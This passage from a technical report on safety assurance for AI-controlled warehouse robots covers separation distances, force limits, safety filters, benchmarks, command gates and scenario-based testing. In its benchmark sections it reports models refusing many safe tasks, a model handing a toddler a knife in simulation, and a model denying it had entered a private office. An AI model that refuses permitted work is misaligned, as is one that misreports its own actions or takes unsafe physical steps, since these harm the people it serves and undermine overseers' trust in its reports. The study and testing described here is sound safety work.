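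A third option is to track people continuously. Software can calculate every position that the person and the robot could reach in the next moments, and let the robot move only if the two sets do not overlap. According to *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024), a robot can then keep working about 20 centimetres from someone. The safety case would then depend on the tracking, which has to work at a distance that leaves almost no time to correct a mistake.

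### Assumptions passed from one team to another

The worker and the warehouse robot approach each other at 3.1 metres per second, so each extra tenth of a second of reaction time adds 31 centimetres to the required separation distance. *A Multisensory Edge-Cloud Platform for Opportunistic Radio Sensing in Cobot Environments* (2021) counts the time needed to detect the worker, including any processing on a remote computer, as part of the reaction time. The perception team's claim about how quickly the detector works is therefore an assumption in the control team's calculation.

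The illustrative robot shows what happens if nobody compares the two. Its detector has half a second to report a person who comes within 1.9 metres, which is enough distance if the person is standing still. If the person is walking towards the robot, the required separation is 3.5 metres, given a reaction time of 0.7 seconds (0.5 for the detector and 0.2 for the brakes). The perception team must then show that the detector works from almost twice as far away, where a kneeling worker looks smaller and a pallet is more likely to block its view. Otherwise the robot has to slow to about 0.4 metres per second wherever the detector is the only protection.

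The other terms in the formula contain assumptions too.

| Assumption | What has to make it true | What could make it false |
|---|---|---|
| The robot reacts within the stated time | Sensors, computer and brake circuit | An overloaded processor that falls behind the camera |
| It slows at 3 m/s² | Brakes, tyres and floor | A spilled drink, or a heavier load than planned |
| It never exceeds 1.5 m/s | A speed limiter | A policy that speeds up during the reaction time |
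| Positions are right to within 0.2 m | Detector and scanner | Glare from a reflective vest |
| Nobody moves faster than 1.6 m/s | Site rules and training | A worker who runs to catch a falling box |

A worker running at 3 metres per second would need 3.0 metres of separation instead of 2.0. *A Safety-Aware Kinodynamic Architecture for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021) states two of the simplified formula's assumptions, that the robot holds its speed while reacting and that it then brakes at a constant rate. A safety case needs separate evidence for each row.

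Simulation can test some rows but not others. For instance, it can show what happens if an image arrives late while the robot is turning, but it cannot confirm a braking rate that the engineers entered into the simulation.

### When the robot may touch someone

A two-metre gap would keep the robot from picking goods whenever a worker is using the next shelf. The standard therefore allows a second approach, power and force limiting, which lets the robot touch a person if the contact is gentle enough. *Safety-aware time-optimal motion planning with uncertain human state estimation* (2022) explains that the speed limit then depends on the robot's mass and shape and on tables of the maximum permitted force and pressure.

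*Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) describes how to turn a force into a speed. The calculation treats the part of the body as a spring of stiffness *k*. In a collision at speed *v*, the energy available to compress the spring is ½*mv*², where 1/*m* is the sum of 1/(robot's effective mass) and 1/(effective mass of the body part). A spring pushed to the maximum force *F* stores *F*²/(2*k*). Setting the two equal gives the highest permitted speed:

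*v* = *F* / √(*mk*)

Suppose, for illustration, that the chest has a force limit of 280 newtons, a stiffness of 25,000 newtons per metre and an effective mass of 40 kilograms. If the loaded robot weighs 120 kilograms, it may touch someone's chest at no more than 0.32 metres per second. At its full speed of 1.5 metres per second, the force would be about 1,300 newtons. The arm alone, with an effective mass of 4 kilograms, could move at up to 0.9 metres per second.

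These speeds assume that the worker can move backwards. If the worker's back is against a rack, the base's limit halves to 0.16 metres per second, even before the engineers apply the stricter force limits for trapped body parts. The robot could reasonably keep its distance from people while driving, and rely on force limits while its base is stopped at a shelf and its arm moves slowly.

Pressure needs its own limit because a narrow edge can cut at a force that would be harmless from a padded elbow. The manufacturer can round the robot's own edges but not those of the objects it picks up, so a robot holding an open box cutter can injure someone while staying well within its force limit.

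### Correcting unsafe commands

The separation distance determines when a robot must stop. A control barrier function can instead adjust the robot's commands continuously, so the robot slows down or goes around a person rather than switching to a fallback, as it would with an override. *EmbodiedGovBench* (2026) calls these functions a leading formal approach to enforcing safety constraints in robotics.

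Engineers begin by choosing a quantity *h* that is positive when the robot is safe and zero at the edge of danger. If the robot must stay at least half a metre from an object, *h* can be the distance to it minus 0.5 metres. They then require every command to satisfy this condition:

rate of change of *h* ≥ −α*h*

Here α is a positive number the engineers choose. The condition allows *h* to fall quickly when it is large. As *h* approaches zero, the maximum rate at which it can fall also approaches zero, so a robot that starts on the safe side never crosses the boundary.

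The filter works between the policy and the motors. Many times a second, it takes the policy's command and looks for the closest command that meets the condition. If the policy's command already meets the condition, the filter passes it on unchanged.

Suppose the illustrative robot is driving towards a pillar and α is 1 per second. At 2.5 metres from the pillar, the condition permits up to 2 metres per second, so the filter leaves the policy's speed of 1.5 metres per second unchanged. At 1.5 metres, the filter reduces the speed to 1 metre per second, and at half a metre it stops the robot. The filter limits only movement towards the pillar, so the robot can drive past if the policy steers to one side. This avoids some of the needless stops that a simpler safety channel would cause.

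The mathematical guarantee holds only for the robot and surroundings described in the equations. If the detector places a worker 60 centimetres too far away, the filter keeps the robot half a metre from the wrong place, so the robot can touch the worker while *h* is still positive. A worker whom the detector misses has no effect on the filter.

An incorrect model of the robot's motion is just as serious. The pillar example assumes that the wheels follow every speed command, which requires the robot to slow at up to 1.5 metres per second squared. On an oily floor where it can slow at only 0.5, it would need 2.25 metres to stop, but the filter first intervenes 2 metres from the pillar, so the robot would hit it at half a metre per second. The engineers could include the braking distance in *h* to make the filter act earlier, but they would still have to know how slippery the warehouse floor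 can get.

Sometimes no command can satisfy the condition. If one worker approaches from each end of an aisle, every movement may take the robot closer to one of them, and even if it stops, a person can still walk into it. The designers have to decide in advance what the robot does in such cases. Stopping is the natural choice for a wheeled robot, but not for one that has to balance.

A simulator can test the safety filter in thousands of difficult encounters and find cases where no command meets the filter's safety conditions. But if the simulator uses the same equations of motion as the filter, those runs mostly confirm that the filter's algebra is correct. Braking distances measured on the actual floor are better evidence for the most important assumption, which is that the robot can stop within the distance the filter predicts.

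### Arguing for a policy with nothing in between to check

A conventional planner produces a path that engineers can check against the separation distance, but an end-to-end policy may not produce one. The manufacturer can still make three kinds of argument about such a policy.

One approach is to have the motor controllers cap the robot's speed, acceleration and force, and keep the arm within a fixed space, whatever the policy outputs. The separation calculation needs such a cap because it assumes a top speed of 1.5 metres per second, which a learned policy does not guarantee. The cap has to apply to the whole robot. If the base drives at 1.5 metres per second while the arm reaches forward at 1.0, the gripper approaches the worker at 2.5, and the separation distance rises from 2.0 to 2.4 metres even if both parts stop within half a second. Limits restrict how much harm a wrong movement can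 do, though they cannot show that a movement is sensible.

Many vision-language-action models output a short sequence of future movements at a time, so a separate program can check each sequence before the arm moves. The program calculates the space that the arm would sweep through and rejects the sequence if the arm would come too close to a person. It needs its own sensors to locate people, because the model doesn't provide that information. It also has to repeat the check while the arm is moving, because a worker can walk 1.6 metres during a one-second sequence.

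The remaining evidence comes from tests of the whole behaviour, on real robots, in physics-based simulators or in video world models. A tester stages a situation, such as a worker reaching across the robot for a box, and judges only the outcome. If the outcome is good, the tester still can't tell whether the robot avoided the worker because it recognised an arm or because the box happened to be on the other side. A manufacturer therefore learns more by varying one detail at a time, for instance by moving the box and leaving the worker where they are.

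In other robots, a language model turns the instruction into a plan in words or code, and a learned policy carries out each step. The movements are still hard to check, but engineers can read the plan and look for dangerous tasks before the robot starts.

### Dangerous tasks

A robot can stay within every distance and force limit and still hurt someone by misunderstanding its task. Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, give examples such as putting a soft toy on a hot stove or serving peanuts to someone with an allergy. In one demonstration, they asked a model over a video call whether it could use the tool on the left, which was a knife, on whatever was on the board. The model approved when the board held a banana but objected when it held a hand. In another trial, it refused to cut the banana because its rules required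 it to protect fragile items.

Sermanet and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced the ASIMOV benchmark. They had AI models add hazards to ordinary pictures from robots' cameras and write instructions to go with each scene. They also turned hospital injury reports into written scenarios. Models then judged whether each instruction was undesirable, and the researchers compared the answers with human votes.

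Gemini 1.5 Pro agreed with people 83.6% of the time in normal use. The researchers also gave it "constitutions", lists of safety rules placed ahead of the question. The constitution with the best average scored 87.7% in normal use and 80.9% when another instruction told the model to swap good and bad, an average of 84.3%. Without a constitution, the model scored only 33.6% under that instruction, partly because the researchers asked it a different question. The best constitution ran to about 300,000 characters, too long for most people to review. Sermanet and colleagues say these constitutions are for research and not for uses that need safety guarantees.

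The second version of the benchmark was closer to the decisions a robot has to make. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 319 written scenarios, 287 generated videos and 164 images paired with a physical limit, such as a maximum load. The leading models of the time identified the likely injury in text with 92.3% average accuracy. The best result for judging how an action would change the danger was 74%. When asked to point only to objects a robot could handle within its stated limits, the models broke those limits in 38.6% to 75% of cases.

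In the video test, models had to name the last moment at which a humanoid robot could have prevented the injury. Gemini 2.5 Pro was off by about 0.75 seconds on average. A walking worker covers 1.2 metres in that time, so the model's judgement would be a poor replacement for a laser scanner. Jindal and colleagues also found that smaller, faster models, which are the most likely to fit on a robot's own computer, generally did worse. After training on 200 further examples, their robotics model broke limits least often, so some of this weakness is easy to reduce.

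Models have improved since, but newer tests still find large gaps. *EmbodiSafety* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) asked models to choose among responses such as proceeding, refusing, asking a question, adding a precaution or calling for human help. To pass, a model also had to identify the risk and propose a suitable way to handle it. For example, a robot about to hand someone a knife blade first should recognise why that is dangerous before choosing what to do. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, passing 56.1% of the single-image tasks and 61.5% of the image-sequence tasks.

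It was too cautious more often than it was reckless. It went ahead without a needed precaution in about 4% of the relevant cases, but held back in 49.2% of the single-image tasks that were safe to carry out. In a warehouse, that would bring back the needless stops that tempt people to bypass protection. Training two small models on safety examples raised their scores, but on the image sequences they then held back in 71.9% of safe cases. The scoring is also lenient about precautions, since an answer passes if it includes at least half of those in the reference answer. A robot that turns the blade away but does not wait for the person to grasp the handle could pass.

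Answering questions about pictures is also easier than running a robot. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) tested five Claude models on six everyday situations, first by asking them written questions and then by having them control a simulated robot. Their written answers were nearly always safe. In the simulator they often misunderstood their surroundings, and the small model Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. The researchers designed these situations to provoke failures, so the 30% figure does not estimate how often this would happen in real homes. The comparison still shows that a written test can overestimate how safely a model will act. Another model, Fable 5.1, denied entering a private office in 62 of 100 runs although it knew or suspected that it had. A manufacturer should therefore take its records from the robot's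 sensors, not from the model's account.

Refusals are rare on real hardware too. *AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison* (Popular AI, 2026) reports on RoboHarm, a test that gave five deliberately hazardous tasks to three models controlling two-armed robots. The models explicitly refused 22 times in 300 trials, and 20 of those refusals came from one model on one task.

Google DeepMind has since extended the ASIMOV series to models that direct a robot through a whole job. It describes ASIMOV-Agentic as a test of whether these models refuse tasks beyond the robot's limits, trigger a protective stop when a person comes too close, avoid passing unsuitable tasks to the learned policy, and ask for help when an instruction is unclear. A further test, ASIMOV-Jailbreak, followed in November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Releases Benchmark for Robotics Jailbreak Resistance*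 (2026). *ARC* (2026) points out that passing ASIMOV-Agentic does not certify a complete robot or settle what a particular robot may do at a particular site.

### Gates for commands to language models

Since a model may fail to refuse, engineers can put a separate gate in front of it. Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems*, present one called SafeGate, which handles a command as follows:

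1. A language model lists the hazards of the task itself, of the surroundings and of the person the robot is serving. It also lists missing facts that matter.
2. The system matches each hazard to a template written by people, which contains the conditions for preventing it.
3. Fixed rules reject the command if a severe hazard is unpreventable. They refer it to a person if a hazard has no template or an important fact is missing. Otherwise they approve it.
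4. For an approved command, the system compiles a contract of conditions that must hold throughout, conditions to check before particular actions, and conditions that halt the robot.
5. A program steps through the plan symbolically to look for violations, and a monitor checks the contract again while the robot works.

Obi and colleagues used 230 written tasks to compare SafeGate with two language models working alone and with two earlier systems, SELP and RoboGuard, which check commands against constraints.

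| System | Safe commands approved | Unsafe commands approved | Ambiguous commands referred to a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeGate | 92.8% | 0% | 28.3% |
| GPT-4o alone | 51.8% | 0% | 91.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash alone | 12.0% | 0% | 71.7% |
| SELP | 85.5% | 26.0% | Not possible |
| RoboGuard | 74.7% | 39.0% | Not possible |

SafeGate was the only system that blocked every unsafe command without also blocking a large share of the safe ones. It was weaker on ambiguous commands, referring fewer than a third of them to a person, far fewer than GPT-4o alone did. Obi and colleagues give the example of a command to take a bottle from a fridge to someone in a bedroom when nobody has said what the bottle contains.

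The perfect score on unsafe commands is based on 100 examples, and a gate that let through 2% of unsafe commands would still have a 13% chance of blocking all 100. The researchers wrote the initial templates and the benchmark, so the templates may suit these tasks better than those in a real warehouse. In a separate simulation, SafeGate blocked all 30 hazardous tasks, but a gate that blocked everything would have done the same. The results from a real robot are only qualitative.

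More fundamentally, the fixed rules can act only on hazards that the language model lists. If the model does not list the danger of a knife near a hand, and lists no other problem, the gate approves the command by default. *LEASH* (2026) presents another safety layer, with three gates that work with almost any model. Its planner and gates share one safety policy, so a hazard missing from that policy could get past all of them.

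A gate working on its own would have to catch almost every dangerous job to meet the failure budget. Suppose the illustrative robot does 60 jobs an hour and 1 in 1,000 would bring an exposed blade close to someone's hand. If the manufacturer allows 10^-6 blade injuries an hour, and every missed job causes one, the gate may miss only 1 dangerous job in 60,000. None of these benchmarks is large enough to demonstrate a miss rate that low.

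The manufacturer can remove most of the problem with a much simpler rule. The warehouse has a record of every item, so its software can reject any job that involves an unpackaged blade, and the operating domain can exclude such items. A gate would still be useful for hazards missing from the records, such as a jar that has broken on the shelf. In that case, the robot can stop and call a worker to clear the glass.

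## Choosing test scenarios and measuring coverage

The arguments about detection, distance and braking have to hold in the situations the robot will meet, so the test team has to decide which of those situations to test. A scenario is a test situation described by its participants, layout, conditions and course of events. The chosen scenarios have to include the dangerous ones, and the team has to be able to explain to an assessor what it left out.

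### From hazards to test cases

For the illustrative warehouse robot, the team can collect situations from several places:

- The hazard analysis supplies accidents that nobody has seen yet, such as the robot moving off while a worker is still reaching underneath it.
- Incident records supply behaviour that designers tend not to expect, like Kenji Urada's hop over the fence.
- Site logs show how often workers kneel, carry boxes or step out from behind racks. They contain few rare events, and the robot's own logs leave out any worker whom its sensors missed.

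The team then has to turn each situation into something a simulator can run. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (Hodge, Paterson and Alexander, 2026) distinguishes three levels of detail for scenarios. A functional scenario is a description in words, a logical scenario gives each parameter a range, and a concrete scenario fixes a value for every parameter.

| Level | Example |
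|---|---|
| Functional | The robot moves off while a worker is reaching underneath it |
| Logical | The hand is 0 to 40 cm above the floor, a new job arrives 0 to 30 seconds after the robot stops, and the light is between 80 and 1,000 lux |
| Concrete | The hand is 12 cm above the floor, the job arrives after 4 seconds, and the light is 110 lux |

Most of the test ranges come from the operating domain. It requires at least 100 lux, but the tests go down to 80 lux because the light monitor may be slightly wrong. The team should also choose values close to any threshold in the software. If the robot has to brake when a worker is 2 metres away, tests at 1.9 and 2.1 metres are more likely to expose a mistake than tests at 1 and 5 metres.

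### Deciding what counts as a pass

The team should write down the pass rule before it runs anything, because afterwards it is tempting to explain a bad result away. *Simulation-Based Testing of RCM-Constrained Robotic Software via Task Manifolds* (2026), which tests robot software on tasks such as withdrawing a needle, checks whether each run finished normally, touched a forbidden region or crossed a boundary. The rule for the warehouse robot could be:

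- A run fails if the robot or its load hits the worker. Contact within the force limits is acceptable while the base is stopped at a shelf.
- It also fails if the robot comes closer than the required separation distance without braking, even if it misses the worker, because luck may have prevented the collision.
- The team counts needless stops separately and compares them with their own limit.
- If the simulator crashes, the run has no result. The team repeats it and reports how often this happened, so that nobody can discard a failure as a technical fault.

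### Grids and combinations of factors

Suppose the team describes an encounter by ten factors and picks four levels of each.

| Factor | Levels |
|---|---|
| Worker's posture | standing, kneeling, bending over, leaning from a ladder |
| Worker's movement | still, approaching, crossing, stepping backwards |
| Part of the body hidden | none, a quarter, half, three quarters |
| Clothing | dark, pale, patterned, reflective vest |
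| Shelf behind the worker | empty, dark, pale, shiny |
| Distance at which the worker comes into view | 2, 2.5, 3 or 5 metres |
| Light | 100, 200, 400 or 800 lux |
| Floor | dry, dusty, damp, wet |
| Robot's speed | 0.4, 0.8, 1.2 or 1.5 metres per second |
| Load | 0, 5, 10 or 15 kilograms |

A full grid of ten factors with four levels each has 4^10, or 1,048,576, combinations to test. If each test takes a minute, one computer needs two years and 100 computers need about a week. A large company could run that many tests in simulation, though never with a real robot. Two more factors with four levels each would multiply the work by 16, to about four months on the same 100 computers.

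Combinatorial testing needs far fewer runs. The team only requires each pair of levels from different factors, such as kneeling and a wet floor, to appear together in at least one test. Ten factors form 45 pairs, each with 16 combinations of levels, so there are 720 combinations to cover. Each test includes one level of every factor, so it covers 45 combinations. At least 16 tests are therefore necessary, and the smallest set in tables by Colbourn (2010) has 24. The tables also include sets that cover every combination of levels for any three or four factors.

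| What the tests cover | Number of tests |
|---|---|
| Every combination of two factors | 24 |
| Every combination of three factors | 112 |
| Every combination of four factors | 508 |
| Every combination of all ten | 1,048,576 |

The case for such small sets comes from studies of software faults. According to NIST's web page *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, one or two factors cause most failures, and all or nearly all failures involve no more than six. Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues (2009) cite estimates that pairwise testing could find between 50% and 97% of software faults.

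Pairwise testing can miss any fault that needs three or more conditions at once. One example is failing to detect the worker from the perception calculation, who kneels in dark clothes in front of a dark shelf. The 24 tests will include someone kneeling in dark clothes and someone kneeling in front of a dark shelf, but perhaps nobody who meets all three conditions. Any three factors have 64 combinations of levels, and 24 tests can include at most 24 of them.

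A set that covers every combination of four factors would include this worker, but timing and the grouping of values remain problems, according to SBA Research (2019), an Austrian research centre. A fault might appear only if a job arrives in the half second after the robot stops. A fault might also lie between two tested levels, since more light does not always help. The Honda braked better at 10 lux than at 20. Some combinations are also impossible, such as a worker leaning from a ladder while walking towards the robot, and the team has to replace those tests without losing the other pairs they contained.

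Running each combination once also reveals little about a robot whose behavior varies between runs. If the robot hits a kneeling worker in 1 run out of 10, a single test has a 90% chance of missing the problem. NIST's pattern comes mostly from conventional software, where a fault often depends on a few explicit conditions. A trained model responds to the whole image, so the team would need evidence before assuming that the model's failures depend on so few factors.

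### Random tests and searches for failure

The team can instead draw encounters at random, in the proportions found in the site logs. The share of encounters that end in failure then estimates how often the simulated robot would fail in that warehouse. A grid can't provide this estimate because it tests rare situations as often as common ones.

Sampled test scenarios have to preserve the correlations between factors. Suppose 2% of the workers the robot encounters are kneeling, 10% wear dark clothes and 20% are in front of a dark shelf. If the team samples each factor separately, all three occur together in 4 of every 10,000 encounters. But workers kneel mainly at the lowest shelves, which are probably also the darkest, so the true figure could be several times higher. Sampling whole encounters from the log and varying them slightly avoids this error.

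Random testing is a slow way to find rare failures. *Systematic and Realistic Testing in Simulation of Control Code for Robots* (2015) describes a method from microchip design that starts with random tests, then biases the generator towards rare events the tests have not yet reached. Huck, Ledermann and Kröger (2020), in *Simulation-based Testing for Early Safety-Validation of Robot Systems*, argue that random and exhaustive testing are often impractical for finding hazards because people can behave in so many ways. They used an optimisation algorithm to search for dangerous behaviour by a simulated worker in an industrial robot cell.

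A search of this kind could work as follows for the warehouse robot:

1. Run a scenario and record the smallest gap between the robot and the worker.
2. Change something, for instance by moving a pallet or having the worker step out earlier.
3. Keep the change if the gap gets smaller.
4. Repeat until the robot hits the worker or the computing budget runs out.

In adaptive stress testing, which engineers developed for aircraft collision-avoidance systems, an algorithm picks each disturbance during the run, such as a late camera image, a slipping wheel or the worker's next step. It receives a reward for causing a collision and a penalty for each unlikely disturbance, so it looks for the most probable way to reach a collision instead of one in which five sensors fail in the same second. The algorithm often learns by trial and error, which Hodge and colleagues consider a drawback because it can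 require millions of training rounds and a carefully designed reward.

A search finds only the kind of failure that its score measures. If the score is the distance between the robot and the worker, the search does not look for dropped boxes. It may also find failures caused by simulator errors, such as a pallet that slides without friction, so the team has to check the failures before it redesigns the robot. The share of failing tests estimates the failure rate only if the team weights each test by how likely it is in real operation.

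### Two companies' simulated tests

In *Bridging Research and Practice in Simulation-based Testing of Industrial Robot Navigation Systems*, Khatiri, Viña Barrientos and colleagues (2025) describe a search for test scenarios at ANYbotics, a Swiss maker of four-legged inspection robots. They built five simple layouts, including two boxes with a gap between them and a narrow corridor. An evolutionary algorithm then moved, resized and rotated the obstacles to bring the simulated robot as close to them as possible. A run succeeded if the robot reached its goal in time without a collision. The robot has a safety layer that stops it when its current speed would lead to a collision.

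The search produced 429 tests against an experimental navigation program, A. The researchers ran the same tests on a newer program, B, and then produced another 422 tests against B.

| Program | Tests designed against | Successful runs | Runs ended by the safety layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 40.3% | 42.2% |
| B | A | 71.2% | 7.7% |
| B | B | 68.3% | 11.1% |

The first two rows do not compare the programs fairly, because the search had looked for A's weaknesses. It is fairer to compare each program on the tests designed against it, and B still does much better, with 68.3% against A's 40.3%. The tests also showed that A struggled with gaps narrower than 1.5 metres, where it either drove in dangerously or looked for another way round until time ran out. For a safety case, a stop by the safety layer is better than a collision, but A relied on that layer in more than two runs out of five.

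ANYbotics then used the method for six months on five versions of its own software. It kept those results confidential, so the evidence for this period is a survey of eight engineers, only three of whom had used the tool. All eight rated the tool effective or very effective at finding unknown failures. One reported that the search had already produced every failure they had seen. But field tests of the released software revealed two new types of failure, and the engineers asked for simulated tests aimed at each. Using field failures to design new simulated tests is good practice, although three of the eight found that turning a real failure into a simulated starting point took a lot of effort.

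The engineers wanted more realistic sensor noise, irregular obstacles and obstacles that move. The lack of moving obstacles is the most serious gap for a claim about human safety, since none of the tests included a person walking into the robot's path.

Agility Robotics tests its humanoid against a different hazard, falling over. According to NVIDIA's customer story *Humanoid Robot ‘Digit’ Powered by Whole-Body Control Foundation Model*, Agility's engineers load a customer's building plans into a simulator and script thousands of stress tests that vary aisle width, floor friction, lighting and the force of a shove. They then run the same controller in a second simulator, whose different contact physics exposes further problems.

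The second simulator is a sensible precaution because Agility also trains the controller in NVIDIA's software, and a controller can learn to depend on the quirks of one simulator. NVIDIA describes the tests as probing "every balance-breaking edge case", which thousands of tests cannot do. Ten levels of each of those four factors would make 10,000 combinations, even without varying the direction of the shove or its timing in the robot's stride. The account gives no pass rule, failure count or measure of coverage, so an assessor could not use it as evidence that Digit stays upright.

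### Scenarios written by AI agents

Language models can also propose scenarios. In their October 2026 study, Hodge and colleagues used two models that run on a laptop. One wrote layouts based on a description of the robot, its surroundings and its requirements, and the other criticised them. After the first model revised a layout, a simulator ran it 50 times. If the robot did badly, the software prompted for similar layouts. Otherwise, it prompted for something new.

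The robot under test was a simulated vehicle in a round arena. It had learned by trial and error to visit numbered tiles in order while avoiding obstacles. The researchers compared the agents' layouts with those from two random generators, one placing 1 to 10 extra obstacles and the other 5 to 10. Each method produced 512 layouts, for a total of 25,600 runs per method. The robot succeeded in 82.0% of runs with the first random generator and 79.6% with the second. It succeeded less often and had more collisions in the agents' layouts.

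This does not show that the agents are good at finding weaknesses. They usually chose 10 obstacles and 20 tiles, the maximum allowed, and sometimes exceeded the obstacle limit. The study did not test a random generator set to the same numbers, which might have produced layouts that were just as hard. The agents also covered less of the arena than the random methods and tended to place obstacles along eight directions from the centre. Hodge and colleagues recommend using random generation for breadth and adding the agents' layouts.

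The agents do have an advantage over random generation, because they describe each layout in words. Two of the three lowest-scoring layouts had a dense cluster of obstacles near the robot's starting point, so an engineer would know what to fix. In one of these layouts, the robot had 144 collisions in 50 runs, but only seven runs failed, because a run counted as a success if the robot reached the last tile, even after hitting something. Two of the failed runs ran out of time, and in the other five the robot reached a wrong tile. The study reports collisions separately, but a safety case that quoted only the 86% success rate for this layout would leave them out.

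A manufacturer of warehouse robots would have to extend the method before using it for encounters with workers, since all the obstacles in the study stood still.

### Situation coverage

Whichever method the team uses, an assessor will ask how much of the operating domain the tests have reached. Counting the lines of code that ran does not answer this, because the software may have no code for a situation that its designers forgot. Alexander, Hawkins and Rae (2015), in *Situation coverage*, proposed measuring the range of external situations instead. The simplest version divides the possible situations into cells:

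coverage = cells with at least one test / all valid cells

The word "valid" matters because impossible combinations would otherwise keep the figure below 100% forever.

Alexander and colleagues separate what is present in a test from what happens during it. A simulated worker who stands behind a rack for the whole run is present, but an encounter occurs only if the worker enters the robot's path. *Model-based Test Generation for Robotic Software* (2016) measured such interactions for a robot that hands table legs to a person. The simulated person could ask for up to four legs or get bored and leave, and the researchers recorded which combinations of the person's actions and the robot's responses occurred.

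Researchers have applied situation coverage mainly to simulated versions of real robots. Proma, Hodge and Alexander (2025), in *SCALOFT*, used it for a drone that surveys a mine. They described each flight by five factors with two values each:

- whether the drone has to turn a corner
- whether there is an obstacle on its path
- whether it has to fly near a wall
- whether the mine is lit or completely dark
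- whether a person is present

That makes 2^5, or 32, situations. The software picks situations at random, marks each in a grid, simulates the flight and logs any violation of the requirements to avoid collisions and to slow down near people. In total darkness, the drone flew a short way, turned a corner and hit a bar.

Proma and colleagues added three faults, one at a time, to check whether the method could detect them. They delayed the detection of people by three seconds, simulated a false collision every 20 seconds and relaxed the drone's requirement for reaching each waypoint. Each fault led to a violation that the software detected. This is a modest test, because a three-second delay would probably show up in almost any flight near a person, with or without a coverage grid.

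Comparisons with random testing have been disappointing. Hawkins and Alexander (2019), in *Situation Coverage Testing for a Simulated Autonomous Car*, planted faults in simple driving software and found that situation coverage had only a very slight advantage. They expect it to help more with complex software. For now, the better reason to measure coverage is to show the team and the assessor which cells are still empty.

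Counting a cell as covered because it contains tests assumes that the robot would behave the same way, or at least fail the same way, in every situation the cell includes. SCALOFT's "obstacle on path" cell could include a large box or a thin cable, but the tests the paper describes used a block half a metre wide and 1.8 metres tall. The team needs a reason to believe that such differences do not matter; otherwise, it has to divide the cell. A cell may also contain only easy tests. For the illustrative robot, "kneeling worker" could be covered by a test with someone kneeling in plain view five metres away.

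### What the list omits

Coverage measures the fraction of listed situations that have been tested, so a situation missing from the list does not lower it. Alexander and colleagues give the example of a delivery robot whose software distinguishes dry, wet and icy weather. Testers could cover all three without discovering that the robot was not designed to handle snow.

*Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) describes a wider project on mine drones that centred on getting the drone home safely after a failure such as a lost signal. SCALOFT's five factors do not include a lost signal, so the tests could cover all 32 situations without including a signal loss. Proma and colleagues deliberately kept their grid small and present it as a first version, but an assessor who saw only the coverage percentage would not know that.

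In *SASSI*, Lesage and Alexander (2021) found such omissions in a simulated factory cell, where an arm carries parts between a workbench and a welder. They used STPA to list three hazards and two unsafe commands, then ran 1,000 tests with each of six methods, including random testing and several searches. Every method triggered all five items, so coverage was 100%. The searches did no better than random testing, probably because accidents in this cell were easy to cause without searching for them.

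Yet in many runs a hazard occurred without either of the unsafe commands expected to precede it. In some, the worker collided with an arm that was standing still. The analysis had not considered this case because it treated only the arm's movements as commands. The tests also showed that the arm could reach outside the cell and hit someone there, but the presence sensor stopped it only for people inside. Lesage and Alexander found these gaps because they monitored collisions as well as their expected causes. The warehouse team should do the same in every test, whatever its purpose.

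### Estimating how much is still unseen

Site logs can give a rough idea of how many situations are missing from the list. The method is the Good–Turing estimate, named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing. If *N* is the number of logged encounters and *N*₁ is the number that are the only one of their kind, then:

chance that the next encounter is of a new kind ≈ *N*₁ / *N*

Suppose the manufacturer logs 10,000 encounters and sorts them into kinds, such as "worker kneeling behind a pallet". If 30 of those encounters are the only ones of their kind, about 30 / 10,000, or 0.3%, of future encounters will be of a kind that is not in the log. This is because an encounter removed from the log at random would have a 0.3% chance of being the only one of its kind, and the next encounter in the warehouse has almost the same chance of being of a kind the log doesn't contain. Because the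 estimate is based on only 30 encounters, the true figure could easily be anywhere from about 0.2% to 0.4%.

The estimate depends on several assumptions:

- Future encounters come from the same mix as the logged ones. Temporary staff at Christmas or a second warehouse would change the mix.
- The encounters are independent. If one worker kneels in an odd place five times in an afternoon, the log contains five encounters of that kind instead of one, and the estimate comes out too low.
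- The manufacturer fixed the kinds before looking at the log. With very detailed descriptions, every encounter is unique and the estimate is 100%. With only two kinds, "standing" and "not standing", it is probably zero.
- The log is complete. If the robot's sensors failed to detect a worker, that encounter is missing unless separate cameras recorded it.

If 0.3% of encounters are of a new kind, the illustrative robot would meet one about every 33 hours. These encounters are not necessarily dangerous, and the robot may handle most of them well. But even if it never failed in a familiar encounter, its budget of 1 miss in 10 million would allow it to fail in only 1 out of 30,000 new ones. The team cannot write tests for situations it does not know about, so it needs protection that works without recognising them, such as a laser scanner that stops the robot for any object in its path.

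## Checking the simulator against the real robot

To use simulation results in a safety case, a team has to show that the real robot would behave as the simulated one did in the same situations, or at least no worse. The basic method is the paired trial, in which testers run the same situation on the real robot and in simulation, then compare the outcomes.

### Validating a simulator for one purpose

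UN Regulation No. 171 (available on EUR-Lex), which covers driver assistance in cars, contains one of the few published frameworks for judging a simulator. It defines validation as determining how accurately a model represents the real world "from the perspective of the intended uses of the tool", so a simulator can be valid for one use and not for another. A physics engine that predicts braking distances well may be useless for testing a person detector.

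The manufacturer of the illustrative robot could validate its physics engine as follows:

1. **State the decision that the simulator will inform.** Here, the team wants to know whether a separation distance of 2.0 metres lets the robot stop before a walking worker reaches it on a dry floor.
2. **List the effects that could change the answer.** These include the delay before the brakes respond, the braking rate with different loads, the scanner's update rate and the worker's speed. The pattern on the worker's shirt doesn't matter if the laser scanner triggers the stop.
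3. **Measure those effects on the hardware, and vary each one in the simulator to see how much it matters.** An extra 0.05 seconds of brake delay adds almost 16 centimetres to the required distance, and brakes that are 10% weaker add 13. The team therefore has to know the delay to within a few hundredths of a second.
4. **Set an acceptable error before comparing any results.** The team might decide that the simulator may overstate the smallest gap between robot and worker by at most 10 centimetres. If it understates the gap, the tests are stricter than necessary, which may cost the robot some speed but puts nobody at risk.
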